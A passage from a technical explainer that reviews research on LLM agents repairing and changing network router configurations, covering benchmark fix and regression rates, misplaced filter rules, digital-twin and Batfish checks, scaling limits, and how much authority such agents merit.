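*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on repairing 231 broken configurations. The networks had 20 to 754 routers. The researchers took the layouts from real networks and generated the configurations. Each case had up to eight faults, such as a missing export filter, an entry missing from a prefix list, or an extreme OSPF cost. These faults resemble bad versions of Changes A and C.

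The researchers used Batfish, a program that calculates routes from configuration files, to test each repair against the original network's behaviour. The fix score rises with the number of broken requirements a model restores and falls if it breaks others. If a fault breaks ten requirements and the model restores six but breaks two that were working, the fix score is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the regression rate is 2 out of 12, or 17%.

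GPT-5.2 did best but completely repaired only 25.5% of the cases without breaking anything else. Claude 4.5 Opus completely repaired 24.3%. These models answered in one step, without testing their repairs.

*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) then tested agents on the same cases. These agents could choose which files to read and could edit them in several steps. Some could also run Batfish before submitting a repair.

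| Model and method | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one step | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, one step | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, one step | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent without Batfish | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with Batfish | 40.8% | 1.3% |

Access to Batfish made the GPT-5 mini agent safer but slightly less effective, perhaps because the agent edited more cautiously. This is probably a good trade for an operator, since an engineer can finish an incomplete repair but may not notice a new fault.

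However, the check in this experiment was unusually good because it tested the agent's work against the same requirements that determined its final score. The operator of AS 64500 could derive a similar list of requirements from its last working configuration, but would have to edit it before a deliberate change. For example, a rule that AS 64497 must receive the operator's prefix directly from R2 would reject a correct Change C.

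The figures also don't measure how likely an agent is to get one of the sample changes wrong. About two-thirds of the cases combined several faults, which are harder to repair than one planned edit is to make. Newer models may also do better. The results still show that a model can write a plausible repair that breaks something else, even with the whole configuration available.

### Errors that a syntax check misses

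A syntax check finds misspelled commands and impossible values, but it can't detect a valid AS number that belongs to the wrong neighbour or a missing export filter.

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, studied a less obvious error, in which a model writes a correct rule but the rule goes in the wrong place. Suppose R2's filter has one rule, which permits 203.0.113.0/24. The agent tries to make Change C by adding a rule at the end that denies this prefix. R2 accepts the edit but keeps announcing the prefix, because it follows the first rule that matches.

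In a test on a small invented network, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly, but the engineer hadn't specified where each rule belonged. Placement matters when rules overlap. Mondal and colleagues found overlaps in 140 of 800 routing policies at a large cloud provider but in only 2 of 169 on a university campus, so the risk of misplacing a rule varies greatly between networks.

The Clarify prototype uses Batfish to find a route that the filter would treat differently depending on where the new rule goes. It shows the engineer both outcomes, and she chooses one. The method can halve the remaining positions with each choice, so placing a rule that overlaps with 20 others would take about five choices. However, the prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of the filter.

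Other errors come from how agents work. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran agents 3,840 times on emulated multi-router networks in *NetConfArena*. Agents with weaker models often departed from task details, planned badly, or gave up after an unexpected reply. The four agents tested in *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) could do basic tasks but lost coherence on expert-level ones. A syntax check on each command would miss most of these failures, because every command can be valid while the job remains unfinished.

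### Running Change C through a check

An operator can test a change on a network digital twin, a simulated copy of the network kept up to date with data from the real one. The Internet-Draft *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an engineer states the goal, an agent drafts the change, and the change is tested on the twin under current conditions. The agent then submits a plan to the engineer, who must approve it before another agent changes the routers.

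Formal analysis calculates the result from the configuration instead of running the routers' software. It can test a filter against every possible route, whereas a twin tests only the routes someone has loaded into it. But a twin that runs the real software can also reproduce how routers behave while they converge. For AS 64500, the check could work as follows:

1. The gateway copies the configurations of all three routers and adds simple stand-ins for the two providers.
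2. It applies the agent's edit to the copy of R2.
3. Batfish compares the old and new filters and searches for any route they treat differently.
4. Batfish calculates which routes R1 and R2 would announce after the edit.

| Question | Correct Change C | Whole filter deleted, older default |
|---|---|---|
| Does R2 announce 203.0.113.0/24 to AS 64497? | No | Yes |
| Does R2 announce other routes to AS 64497? | No | Yes, including 198.51.100.0/24 |
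| Does R1 announce 203.0.113.0/24 to AS 64496? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Pass | Refuse |

The check catches the route leak before any other network receives it. It would also catch the misplaced rule, because R2 would still announce the operator's prefix.

The result of checking the deleted filter depends on whether the checker correctly models R2's default. A checker that treats a router without a filter as announcing nothing would pass the deletion, and the real R2 would leak routes. Checkers sometimes differ from real routers. *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025) reports tests in which Batfish accepted a negative local preference, a ranking the operator assigns to a route, while two widely used routing programs rejected it.

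### What the check can't detect

R1's configuration is the same whether its session with AS 64496 is open or has failed. A check based only on configuration files would normally treat the session as working, so it would pass Change C even when the change would take AS 64500 offline. The gateway therefore has to add the session's current state to the configuration data. It also needs traffic measurements to predict an overload on R1's connection.

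Other operators' policies are harder to include. Suppose AS 64496 has an outdated import filter that rejects 203.0.113.0/24. R1 announces the prefix and the session is open, but because of the filter, all incoming traffic has been arriving through AS 64497. AS 64500 can't read its provider's filters, so the stand-in for AS 64496 accepts the prefix. Change C therefore passes every step of the check but takes the network offline.

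The operator can check whether R1 receives incoming traffic from AS 64496. If it doesn't, the provider probably isn't using the route. Public services that show routes from other networks could also confirm whether anyone reaches AS 64500 through AS 64496. AS 64496 could still change its policy just after these checks, so the gateway should make Change C with a confirmed commit and test the connection from outside before confirming.

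Change B doesn't alter the configurations, so comparing them can't show its effect. The gateway would have to simulate the network with the session closed and test whether another route remains.

### Networks too large for formal analysis

A network of three routers is easy to analyse. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Batfish took to find the path of one traffic flow on larger networks. Batfish took more than an hour with 3,000 routers and more than four hours with 6,000. With 8,000, it exhausted the server's one terabyte of memory. Some data centres have over 10,000 routers, so engineers analyse only the part they expect the change to affect.

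The researchers tested whether agents could predict the paths instead. An agent had to give the exact path before and after a change, using tools that extracted the relevant lines from the configurations. With GPT-5.4, the agent was right 99.5% of the time on average for single changes within a data centre of up to 50,000 routers. For networks too large for Batfish, the researchers had to build cases whose answers they could work out themselves, which may have made those cases easier.

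For traffic between data centres, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 48 routers to 73.5% with about 100,000. For combined changes, it fell from 99.5% with 20 routers to 79% with 50,000, because the agent often considered one change and ignored another. An operator should worry about the same mistake when an agent proposes Change B after Change C, though Ding and colleagues didn't test that pair.

The agent also answered questions about a production network with more than 10,000 routers in each of two data centres. It got 92 of 100 right for traffic within a data centre and 73 of 100 for traffic between them. Each question concerned one flow, while a change like C redirects all incoming traffic. If a change affected 20 flows and the errors were independent, an agent with 92% accuracy would predict all 20 correctly only about 19% of the time. These predictions could help an engineer find problems,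 but they are too unreliable to be the only check on a change.

### From laboratory results to production authority

| Experiment | Network | What the agent or model did |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Small emulated networks | Configured and repaired routers |
| Protogeros and colleagues; Asadli and colleagues | 20 to 754 simulated routers | Repaired configuration files |
| Ding and colleagues | Up to about 100,000 generated routers, and a production network with over 20,000 | Predicted paths |

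No agent changed a production network in these experiments. On the production network that Ding and colleagues studied, the agent only answered questions. The results therefore support letting an agent read configurations, draft changes and run checks, but they don't give an error rate for changes that affect customers.

The experiments give some support for letting an agent make Change A on a network as small as AS 64500's. The operator can calculate the new paths in advance, observe them on all three routers afterwards, and restore the old cost if they are wrong. For Change C, a formal check can reliably catch a deleted filter if it models R2 correctly, but the result still depends on two providers whose policies the operator can't test.

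An operator can collect better evidence by having the agent propose changes without making them. Engineers would compare each proposal with their own decision and record any proposal that would have caused harm. If the agent made no harmful proposals in about 300 independent cases of one type, the operator could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful proposals for that type was below 1%. An operator with three such cases a week would need almost two years to reach 300, and the evidence would become less relevant each time the model changed.
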